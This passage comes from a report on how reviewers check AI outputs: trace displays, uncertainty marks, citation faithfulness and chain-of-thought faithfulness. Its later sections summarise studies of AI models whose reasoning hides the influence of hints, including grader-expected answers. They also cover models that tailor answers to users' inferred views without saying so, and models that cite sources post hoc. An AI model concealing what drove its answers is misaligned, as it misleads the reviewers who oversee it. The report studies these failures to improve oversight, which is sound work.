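Only the differences in time and confidence were statistically significant. The gain in corrections was two answers out of 28. With the ordinary display, people often repeated the agent's searches in their own browser, which was slow but gave them an independent check. Some people using HANSEL confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions but didn't check whether it had carried them out correctly. The language model also missed about 14% of the relevant pages, so reviewers who relied on its selection could miss something important.

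Another system, VibeTrace, had a much larger effect on accuracy (Yan, Lei and colleagues, *From Watching to Steering*, 2026). It draws a programming agent's actions as a branching diagram and marks failed steps in red. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where an error had occurred or what had caused it. With the diagram, they got 95% right and took 44.0 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 99.7 seconds with the usual text log.

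These questions told people what to look for, but a reviewer usually has to discover that something is wrong. The diagram should therefore be most useful once a reviewer knows about a problem. VibeTrace also lets users return to an earlier step, add an instruction and start a new branch from there. One user went back to the point before an agent started building an application and told it to settle the design first. The agent then asked about the design before writing any code, and the original branch remained visible in grey. Yan and colleagues did not measure whether people corrected more errors this way.

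A red mark also doesn't help people find a mistake that produces no error message. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that people often decided whether to check an agent's work further based on whether it visibly functioned. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a programming agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of tests that could reveal the particular problem. For example, a program that calculates the calculator bill could run without an error message and still take off $1 only once. A reviewer who only confirmed that every step had finished would miss this, but would discover it by trying an order with a known total.

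None of these experiments compared short records with long ones, so the effect of length alone is unknown. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study in which four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on, and interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking an agent's work instead of reviewing all of it. When someone only spot-checks, a faulty step is more likely to go unread in a longer record.

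People can also catch an agent's mistakes without reading through its record. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed a person working with several AI agents on three laboratory experiments. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors. These figures probably understate what the person could have found, because the agents caught many errors themselves, often by checking code and logs. In one case, the person noticed the measurements drifting towards the wrong kind of structure in the material, which prompted two agents to look for the cause. They found and corrected a bias in how the system chose what to measure.

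## Do warning marks on doubtful passages lead to better corrections?

Reviewers of AI agents often missed mistakes because nothing on the screen showed them where to look. A warning mark shows them where to look but, unlike a source link or a quoted passage, doesn't let them check whether there is an error. A doctor who sees "raised" underlined still has to find the lisinopril line in the note to check it. In some experiments, marks helped people fix or avoid more errors, though reviewers also left many marked errors in place.

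### How software chooses what to mark

One source of warnings is the model that wrote the text. A language model writes in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* describes an experiment that turned these probabilities into a score for each word. If a word has *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

uncertainty = 1 − (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

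A word whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets a score of 1 − √0.36, or 0.4. But a low probability may only mean that there were several good ways to continue. The summary "Lisinopril dose was raised" could equally have begun with "The", so its first word might look uncertain even though it is correct. If the model confidently misread the note, "raised" would look certain even though it was wrong.

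A trained error detector is a separate model that learned from outputs in which people marked or corrected the errors. It can catch a mistake that the first model made confidently, if the mistake resembles those in the detector's training examples.

Software can also compare each phrase with a source document and mark those that the source doesn't support. This suits summaries and extracted data, but a chatbot user may ask a question without providing a source. *HILL* (Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for that situation. The tool sends ChatGPT's answer back to ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) with an instruction to act as an independent fact-checker and list any errors, then highlights the listed passages.

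### Professional translators with and without marks

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested marks on people who correct machine output for a living. They recruited 42 professional translators, half working from English into Italian and half into Dutch. NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model, had drafted translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. In the main task, 12 translators per language corrected the drafts, with three in each of four conditions:

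- no marks
- human-made marks, on passages that at least two of three other translators had changed in the same drafts
- marks from XCOMET-XXL, a detector trained on translation errors that people had labelled
- marks from the translation model's own uncertainty

To create the uncertainty marks, the team ran the model ten times with random parts of its network switched off and measured how much each word's probability varied. The other 18 translators either supplied the corrections used to create the human-made marks or judged the finished work. Each condition had one faster, one average and one slower translator, according to their speed in a practice round.

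No kind of mark made translators consistently faster. Sarti and colleagues compared translators' speed with marks to their own speed in a later round without them. With marks, two-thirds of translators were slower on medical abstracts, by up to a factor of two, and two-thirds were faster on social media posts, by up to a factor of three. The researchers suggest that marks on medical terms led translators to check terminology, while style problems in posts were quick to fix. They also report that marks sped up the Italian group, but the coefficients in their model of editing time indicate the opposite, so the effect on Italian is unclear.

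The table shows how much of the text translators changed and how many errors other professionals then found in a sample of 148 passages. The error counts are averages per translator.

| | Italian: text changed | Italian: major and minor errors left | Dutch: text changed | Dutch: major and minor errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | – | 55 and 95 | – | 39 and 95 |
| No marks | 5% | 19 and 79 | 14% | 24 and 77 |
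| Human-made marks | 12% | 6 and 38 | 10% | 32 and 88 |
| Trained detector | 16% | 28 and 71 | 9% | 30 and 104 |
| Model uncertainty | 13% | 42 and 77 | 11% | 18 and 66 |

Italian translators with marks changed more than twice as much text as those without, while Dutch translators with marks changed about a third less. Sarti and colleagues think cultural differences may partly explain this, but with only three people per condition, individual habits could matter as much.

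In every condition with marks, translators were at least twice as likely to change marked text as unmarked text. The marks may have influenced them, or may simply have been in the right places. To find out, the team compared the marks with the edits of translators who had not seen them. In Italian, the marks matched these edits even better than the edits of translators who had seen them, so they mostly fell where people would have made changes anyway. In Dutch, the match was worse, which suggests that the marks had influenced where translators made some of their edits.

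Overall quality ratings hardly differed between conditions, and error counts differed in no consistent direction. In Dutch, translators left the fewest errors with uncertainty marks, and more with human-made marks than with no marks. In Italian, translators left the fewest errors with human-made marks and the most with uncertainty marks, including over twice as many major errors as those with no marks.

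### Serious errors that the researchers planted

The best evidence that warning marks help comes from 13 serious errors the team planted in the drafts, such as a deleted "no", swapped numbers and wrong acronyms.

| | Planted errors with a mark | Planted errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | – | 44% |
| Human-made marks | 65% | 63% |
| Trained detector | 62% | 60% |
| Model uncertainty | 100% | 60% |

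Translators with marks fixed 16 to 19 percentage points more of these errors, a difference that did not show in the overall quality ratings. The marks on the errors may not explain the whole difference. One wrong acronym had no human-made mark in either language, yet translators given human-made marks fixed it 58% of the time, while those without marks never did. Perhaps marks elsewhere in the text made people read more closely, or the groups with marks happened to include more thorough translators.

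The uncertainty marks covered every planted error, but translators still left 40% of the errors in place. In one sentence, the draft was missing the "no" from "no significant differences", which reversed a medical finding. Three of the six translators without marks restored it, compared with two of the six who had an uncertainty mark there. With a difference of one person, the marks probably didn't do harm here, but they clearly weren't enough to ensure the correction.

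### Why human-made marks were only modestly better

Sarti and colleagues intended the human-made marks to show what a near-perfect detector might achieve. However, the marks were based on what three people had changed, and translators often disagree about what needs changing. An error that two of the three overlooked got no mark, which is why the marks covered only 65% of the planted errors. The marks could also fall on wording that two people disliked but a third would keep. Translators who saw the human-made marks changed 37% of the marked text in Italian and 26% in Dutch, compared with between 20% and 28% for the automatic marks.

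Another reason is that professional translators read every sentence anyway, so a mark can add little when they would have found the problem without it. The team found that translators in different conditions agreed on about 73% of the text they edited, although the marks overlapped much less.

Translators didn't much like the marks either. Several called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes", and only one person with human-made marks said they made editing faster and easier. Everyone had practised with the trained detector's marks, so some may have learned not to rely on any marks. Most also said marks had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but the results for the planted errors contradict this. Sarti and colleagues conclude that more accurate detectors may not be enough to make marks useful.

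### Marks in computer code

Marks based on other people's corrections looked more promising than marks based on model uncertainty in an earlier study of programmers, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). Thirty programmers each had up to ten minutes to fix each of three pieces of faulty code from Codex, a long-outdated OpenAI model.

One version of the tool marked tokens that Codex had given a low probability. Another marked tokens that a programmer would probably need to edit. To choose the tokens for the second version, the team had six other programmers correct each piece of code, then marked whatever at least four of them had changed.

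| | No marks | Model uncertainty | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the corrected code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Average time | 9.28 minutes | 9.58 minutes | 8.61 minutes |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |

The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. Programmers were significantly faster with predicted-edit marks than with uncertainty marks, and they added significantly less code than programmers without marks. This is a best case because people had already corrected the same code, whereas a commercial tool would have to predict edits to code nobody had seen before.

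The uncertainty marks often fell on ordinary, correct words such as "class" and "return", and programmers mostly ignored them. They left 73.9% of these tokens unchanged, compared with 76.8% when the same tokens had no mark. They left 35.3% of the tokens with predicted-edit marks unchanged, compared with 53.5% when those tokens had no mark. So colour alone had little effect, but programmers responded when they could believe the marked token was wrong.

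Even good marks left people unsure what to do. One programmer didn't know whether to delete the marked code, add to it or rewrite the whole line. A mark may also encourage people to stop too early. In one task, deleting a marked "0" made the code pass every test the researchers supplied, but the code still failed in one special case. Programmers in all three conditions submitted this partial fix at similar rates, but those with the predicted-edit mark submitted it soonest.

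### Marks in search and medical answers

Marks more clearly helped when people could easily look up the doubtful fact. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), people used a search tool based on GPT-3.5 to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. For one car, the tool tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look smaller. Without marks, people relied too much on such wrong figures.

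In a second experiment, participants who saw colours reflecting the model's confidence in its answer noticed wrong information much more often than those who did not, and were more than twice as accurate on the misleading choice. One likely reason is that the error was a single number, so participants who saw it marked as doubtful knew exactly what to look up.

Similar colours did not help people answer medical questions more accurately. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 people without medical jobs saw eight answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw each word on a red background that was darker where the model was less certain. This group agreed with 73.0% of the answers, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no marks. They also agreed with more of the wrong answers (57.3%, compared with 51.7%), and their overall accuracy was no better (64.8%, compared with 65.7%).

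According to the paper, models are often overconfident when they are wrong. A false statement may therefore have a pale background, which a reader could take as a sign that the statement is correct. This resembles the problem with evidence highlights, which made students accept more wrong answers.

Another group saw a diagram with an uncertainty score for each step of the argument. They agreed with the AI no more often than people who saw no marks, but they opened fewer of its links and ran fewer web searches. They seem to have used the scores instead of checking, although warnings are meant to prompt checks.

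Marks can also make people too suspicious. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) warns that highlighting a model's uncertainty can make people think it less accurate and useful, so that they resist its advice in general, not only its bad advice. In the terms used for reviewers' decisions, this would raise *d* and lower *a*. The red backgrounds in the medical experiment seem to have done the reverse.

### Colours that people trust and prefer

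Studies that ask people what they think of the marks report more favourable results. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, an AI answer and a source text that they were told to treat as accurate. They first rated the plain answer, then the same answer with colours or numbers showing how well each part agreed with the source. The colours ran from red for false to green for true.

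The favourite design coloured every phrase. The table gives average ratings out of 7 for this design and for the plain answer.

| | Plain answer | Every phrase coloured |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first experiment | 2.63 | 3.31 |
| Ease of checking, first experiment | 4.29 | 4.74 |
| Trust, second experiment | 2.75 | 3.67 |
| Ease of checking, second experiment | 4.81 | 5.03 |

Trust rose significantly in both experiments, but ease of checking rose significantly only in the first. In the second, participants rated two designs that scored individual words as harder to check than the plain answer. That experiment used longer answers with more coloured words, which may have overwhelmed people.

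Neither rating shows that people caught more errors, because nobody had to find or correct one. A person may find a coloured answer easy to check because they believe the colours. That works only if the colours are right, and here they always were, at least by design, so participants never had to deal with a false phrase in green. The researchers assigned the scores by hand in the first experiment. In the second, software calculated them by comparing the faulty answer with a correct version, which a real tool would not have.

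Higher trust is also an odd measure of success when about half the answer was wrong. For example, it described *Austin Powers in Goldmember* as a documentary. Do and colleagues argue that the colours helped people adjust their trust. Participants who had rated the plain answer as accurate trusted the system less after seeing the colours, while the rest trusted it more. But only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had rated the answer as accurate. People selected for unusually high ratings also tend to give ratings closer to the average later, even without a change like the added colours.

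The earlier paper *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) gives the same figures for the first experiment and also tests the effect of showing evidence. Numbered references and highlights in the source text also raised trust, but participants rated the answer as harder to check with them (3.81, compared with 4.29). In contrast, the basketball checkers, who had actually used links to look for errors, rated them as making their task easier.

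### How misses and false alarms affect the workload

A real detector misses some errors and marks some correct text. This table uses invented rates to show one detector at three settings on 100 sentences, 10 of which contain an error.

| Setting | Errors marked | Correct sentences marked | Total to check | Errors without a mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few marks | 6 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Moderate | 8 | 9 | 17 | 2 |
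| Many marks | 9 | 27 | 36 | 1 |

At the moderate setting, a reviewer who checks only the marked sentences does 17 checks instead of 100 and can find 8 of the 10 errors. Each further error takes more checks to find. Moving from few marks to moderate adds 8 checks and reveals 2 more errors, while moving from moderate to many adds 19 checks and reveals only 1 more. To find the last error, the reviewer would have to check all 64 remaining sentences.

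HILL was less accurate than any of these settings. On 128 test questions, it flagged 24 of 38 wrong answers and 28 of 90 correct ones. At those rates, it would mark about 34 of the 100 sentences. Only about 6 of those would be wrong, and about 4 errors would go unmarked. Detectors based on current models should do better, but as the AI that writes the text makes fewer errors, a larger share of marks will be false alarms. With 1 error in 100 sentences instead of 10, the moderate setting would still mark about 10 correct sentences, and only about one mark in 13 would be on an error.

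The table also assumes that reviewers fix every marked error, which the translators did not. If a detector marks a share *m* of the errors, and reviewers fix a share *f* of marked errors and *u* of unmarked ones, then

share of errors fixed = *m*·*f* + (1 − *m*)·*u*

The translators fixed 60% of planted errors when every error had an uncertainty mark, and 44% when there were no marks. At the same rates, reviewers of the 100 sentences would fix an average of 4.4 of the 10 errors without marks. With moderate marks, they would fix 5.7 if they read the unmarked sentences as carefully as before, but only 4.8 if they skipped them. With few marks, reviewers who skipped the unmarked sentences would fix 3.6, fewer than with no marks.

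False reassurance could therefore cancel the benefit of a detector that misses many errors. In a survey of 17 people, participants were less critical of factual statements in HILL than in ordinary ChatGPT. Leiser and colleagues warn that this could increase overreliance when the tool misses a hallucination. They did not measure how many errors people caught with HILL.

### Suggesting a correction and showing the evidence for it

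Software could also propose a correction and show the evidence for it. In the lisinopril summary, it would underline "raised", suggest "reduced" and display the line from the note. The doctor could see what was supposedly wrong, confirm it and fix it with one click. Sarti and colleagues propose combining marks with suggested edits so that translators can see why a passage is marked. Suggested edits would also help the programmer who didn't know what to do with marked code.

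HILL explains why it flagged each passage and lists web pages in support of the answer, but it doesn't suggest new wording. The evidence is weak, because ChatGPT supplies the web addresses and the tool checks only that they work. About half the addresses failed in early trials, and a working one may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. One of five people interviewed about the tool said they would look at the flagged passages first and then at the sources, which is how a warning and evidence should work together.

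Neither team tested whether reviewers make better corrections when they see a suggested edit with its evidence. The main risk is that the suggestion, also an AI output, may be wrong. At the moderate setting, the software would propose 17 edits, 9 of them to sentences that were already correct. A reviewer who accepted them all would fix at most 8 errors and could introduce 9 new ones. A fair test would give every reviewer the same marks, add suggested edits for some and edits with evidence for others, and count both the errors they fixed and the correct sentences they made worse.

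## Does it matter whether the evidence shown is what the model used?

A reviewer who sees a line from a doctor's note beside an AI's claim may assume that the claim came from that line. The model may instead have relied on something it learned in training and found the line afterwards. This makes little difference to a reviewer who is only checking whether a summary agrees with the note, but it matters more to someone who wants to know why the model made a mistake or where it is likely to make the next one.

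### Existence, support and influence

A passage shown as evidence can have three separate properties: it exists and the quotation is accurate, it supports the claim, and it influenced the answer.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) discusses citations in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers with the help of documents found by a search. In one example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany and cites a page that names Berlin. If the model already had the answer from its training and chose the page because it agreed, the page supports the answer but did not influence it. The paper calls this post-rationalization. The reader sees the same answer and citation whether or not the model took the answer from the page.

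The model might also cite a real page about Berlin's nightlife that doesn't support the claim, just because the word "Berlin" appears there. A passage can influence an answer without supporting it. If a model misread the line about the lisinopril reduction and wrote "Lisinopril dose was raised", a link to that line would accurately show where the error came from.

Even a passage with all three properties may not be good enough for the reader's purpose. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on AI health information, recommends also checking a source's study design, date and population. A trial in adults, for example, could support a general statement about a drug but be weak evidence for a child's dose.

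### Why a link may not show where an answer came from

Some systems write the answer first and then search for passages that support it. Others retrieve documents before answering but still add the citations through a separate search afterwards. In both cases, the search looks for text that resembles the finished claim, so it can find a good match even if the claim came from the model's memory or a lucky guess.

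Citations that a model writes as it answers may reflect what it used, but nothing guarantees this. SymGen, the system behind the basketball summaries, is a partial exception, because each linked number comes from the linked cell.

Wallat and colleagues tested whether the citations a model writes with its answer reflect the evidence it used. They used Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model first answered questions using five Wikipedia passages. The team then copied a few words from each answer onto the end of a different passage and asked the question again. When the model repeated the original statement, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage came from a random document, and 57% of the time if the passage was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before.

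Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a comparison with no planted words. When words were planted in relevant passages that the model had not cited before, the model cited those passages for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a set based on web pages. Without the planted words, the rate was zero.

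The comparison mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. The model cited all of these passages before the planting and 79% to 90% of them somewhere in its answer afterward, so the high later rate is not alarming in itself. Wallat and colleagues had reported a rate of 55% for such passages without making this comparison.

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, though the Ledger article was still available.

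These percentages are not error rates for ordinary use, because real documents seldom contain stray fragments of the model's own answer. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model that cited the passage may have been following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words were in it. In the Ledger case, a reviewer who opened the citation would probably notice the problem anyway, because four stray words in a cartoon plot don't establish who starred in a film.

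Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did worse on the web questions (5.9%, compared with 2.9%). The rewards depended only on the answer and, for one agent, its search steps, so a misplaced citation did not reduce them.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that nobody can establish a citation's influence on an answer from the model's inputs and outputs alone. It instead traces citations in a small Llama model to a group of internal components that work together. Reviewers cannot do this during ordinary review, but they can read the cited passage and judge whether it supports the claim.

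### How often do citations fail to support their claims?

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), seven models answered 800 medical questions, producing about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

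The two GPT-4o figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. If they were spread randomly and each answer had five statements, about 83% of answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.7⁵). A reviewer who finds one bad citation therefore has reason to check the rest of that answer. But an unsupported statement may still be true, so a reviewer who rejects every one could reject many true statements.

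AI search tools can also fail at the more basic task of identifying a news article. In February 2025, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study by Columbia University's Tow Center published in CJR, gave eight tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. In 200 queries, Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages. The study did not test whether cited articles supported the tools' claims.

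The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers a task closer to ordinary use. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

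*DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 68% for three AI search engines. The engines often cited an irrelevant page even when a supporting one existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites higher figures from another test, from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The tests used different questions and standards, so the gap doesn't show how much citations have improved. Companies have since replaced many of these models, and current products may do better.

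A citation can also support only part of a sentence. In a *ReportBench* (2025) example, OpenAI's Deep Research credited a training method to "Kulkarni et al." and linked to a real paper that describes the method, but nobody named Kulkarni wrote that paper. A reviewer who checked only the method would approve the sentence. Citations for specialist claims can be even harder to check. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes a chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but, for the reaction conditions, cited papers that used different catalysts or starting materials. The citations looked relevant, and only a reviewer who compared the chemicals would see that the papers did not support the claim.

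### Does a chain of thought disclose what drove the answer?

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something important by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models this way on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as an influence. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

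The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced answers. The rate varied from 39.7% to 89.9% between models, and it also depended on the hint. (The table leaves out a hint that only reordered the options, because it added no text for the reasoning to mention.)

| Hint | Influenced answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
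| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

A reviewer might accidentally give a hint like the professor one. A doctor who asks for a summary and adds "I think we raised the lisinopril" could push the model towards the wrong answer, and the model's reasoning might not mention the remark.

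Young also searched for keywords related to each hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information, though a short final answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a reviewer who sees only the final answer will usually miss the hint's influence.

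These rates depend heavily on the method. Classifying the same answers a second way gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Young reports that a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was higher, at 74.8%, perhaps because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

Two papers also question whether reasoning that omits a hint is necessarily unfaithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations to the same input, so some models may have switched to the hinted answer by chance and had no influence to disclose. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a hint might make a model reconsider an option and find a genuine argument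 for it, which the reasoning then records.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested influences that an AI agent could encounter while reading someone's files. They asked 15 open-weight models for advice on matters such as a county vote about resettling refugees. Information about the user's views appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, such as emails or notes. Some versions stated the user's view, and others only implied it.

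When an answer followed the user's view, all 15 models were less likely to state a decision to tailor it if the information about that view came from a tool rather than the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They were also less likely to state it when they had to infer the view. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in unstated tailoring between tool returns and user messages for seven models but widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less likely to state tailoring based on the user's message.

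The team also asked GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, to detect tailored answers from the largest model in each of eight families. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.71 to 0.73 when it could see the reasoning. Seeing the reasoning raised the score by at most 0.02 when the information came from the user's message, and made no clear difference when it came through a tool.

Reviewers cannot easily look up how faithful a particular model's reasoning is. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently.

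### What does the reviewer need to know?

A reviewer checking a claim against a trusted source needs only evidence that supports the claim, whether or not the model used it. If the note contains "reduced from 20 mg to 10 mg", the summary "Lisinopril dose was reduced" is correct even if the model guessed it from the patient's dizziness. Evidence that the model used a particular line can't replace this check, because a model can use the right line and still summarize it incorrectly.

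Checking whether a source supports the output can also catch some errors that misleading reasoning could hide. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes models that departed from a source they had been told to follow. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts on sources of this kind, the model argued that the source was misinformation before departing from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. A reviewer who read only the reasoning might find Claude's argument responsible and see nothing wrong with GPT-4o's, but could catch both departures by comparing the output with the source.

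Wallat and colleagues argue that in law and medicine it isn't enough for a document to support a claim, because the documents are complex and a reader may struggle to judge whether they support it. But evidence that the model used a document would not show that the model had understood it, so a reader who couldn't judge the document would still need help from someone who could.

Faithfulness matters more when the aim is to predict or fix the system's behavior. Suppose a model writes that the dose was "reduced" whenever a patient is dizzy, without reading the dose line. Its summaries might be right for 20 patients in a row, each with a link to a supporting line. A reviewer who checks every summary can still catch the first wrong one. But a hospital that stops checking after 20 summaries has learned only that the shortcut worked for those patients. It needs to know what drives the answers to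 predict what will happen when a doctor raises a dizzy patient's dose. Even if every summary gets checked, an engineer who believes the model reads the dose line will look for the fault in the wrong place.

There is some evidence that a model's explanations help with such predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. The team measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

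gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if predictions were 80% accurate without explanations and 86% accurate with them, the gain would be 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about what drives the model's answers.

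But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, even though its stated principle implied staying on course again. The predictors were also AI models, so the study doesn't show whether people would benefit from the explanations.

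### When the evidence is real but selective

Even when a cited passage exists, supports the claim and influenced the answer, another passage can show that the claim is wrong. In the lisinopril example, suppose a later line in the note read "Patient called back, will stay on 20 mg." A summary that gave the current dose as 10 mg could still link to the earlier line. If the model had relied on that line, the link would be faithful, but the reviewer would still approve an error.

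This weakens the case for support as well as the case for influence. How much a supporting passage tells the reviewer depends on how easily the system could have found one for a wrong claim. In an invented example, 90% of an AI's claims are correct, and a search finds support for 98% of those. If it finds support for only 5% of wrong claims, as might happen in a single short note, the chance that a supported claim is correct is

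(0.90 × 0.98) / (0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.05) ≈ 99.4%

On the web, where sources often disagree, the search might find support for 60% of wrong claims. The chance would then be 93.6%, not much higher than the 90% the reviewer started with.

*DeepTRACE* found that deep research tools, which search the web and write long reports, gave one-sided answers to disputed questions 54.7% to 94.8% of the time. Such an answer could give the reader a false impression of the evidence even if every citation in it were accurate.

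Faithful reasoning could help if the model had noticed the later phone call and explained why it ignored the call. But the experiments with hints show that reviewers can't count on such disclosures. A separate search for passages that contradict the claim would be more dependable because it doesn't need them, though it could still miss the phone call if the line about it didn't mention lisinopril by name.

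### Errors that no link can show

Even a link with all three properties cannot reveal an omission. Kambhamettu and colleagues show a note in which a doctor cuts a patient's diabetes drug to 5 mg a day because her blood sugar has been dropping, and orders a blood test. If a summary reported the new dose but left out the test, the link for the dose could be accurate, supportive and faithful without giving any sign that the test was missing.

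If the reviewer used the tool to highlight every passage that the summary covers, the line about the test would stay unmarked. But a typical summary was half as long as its note, so many unmarked lines would be details the summary had left out for good reason. The reviewer would still have to read those lines and decide which ones mattered.

A chain of thought would help only if it recorded a decision to leave out the test. If the model had overlooked the line, even a perfectly faithful chain of thought would not mention it. To find this kind of error, the reviewer has to start from the note, for example by listing its dose changes, tests and follow-up visits and checking the summary for each one.
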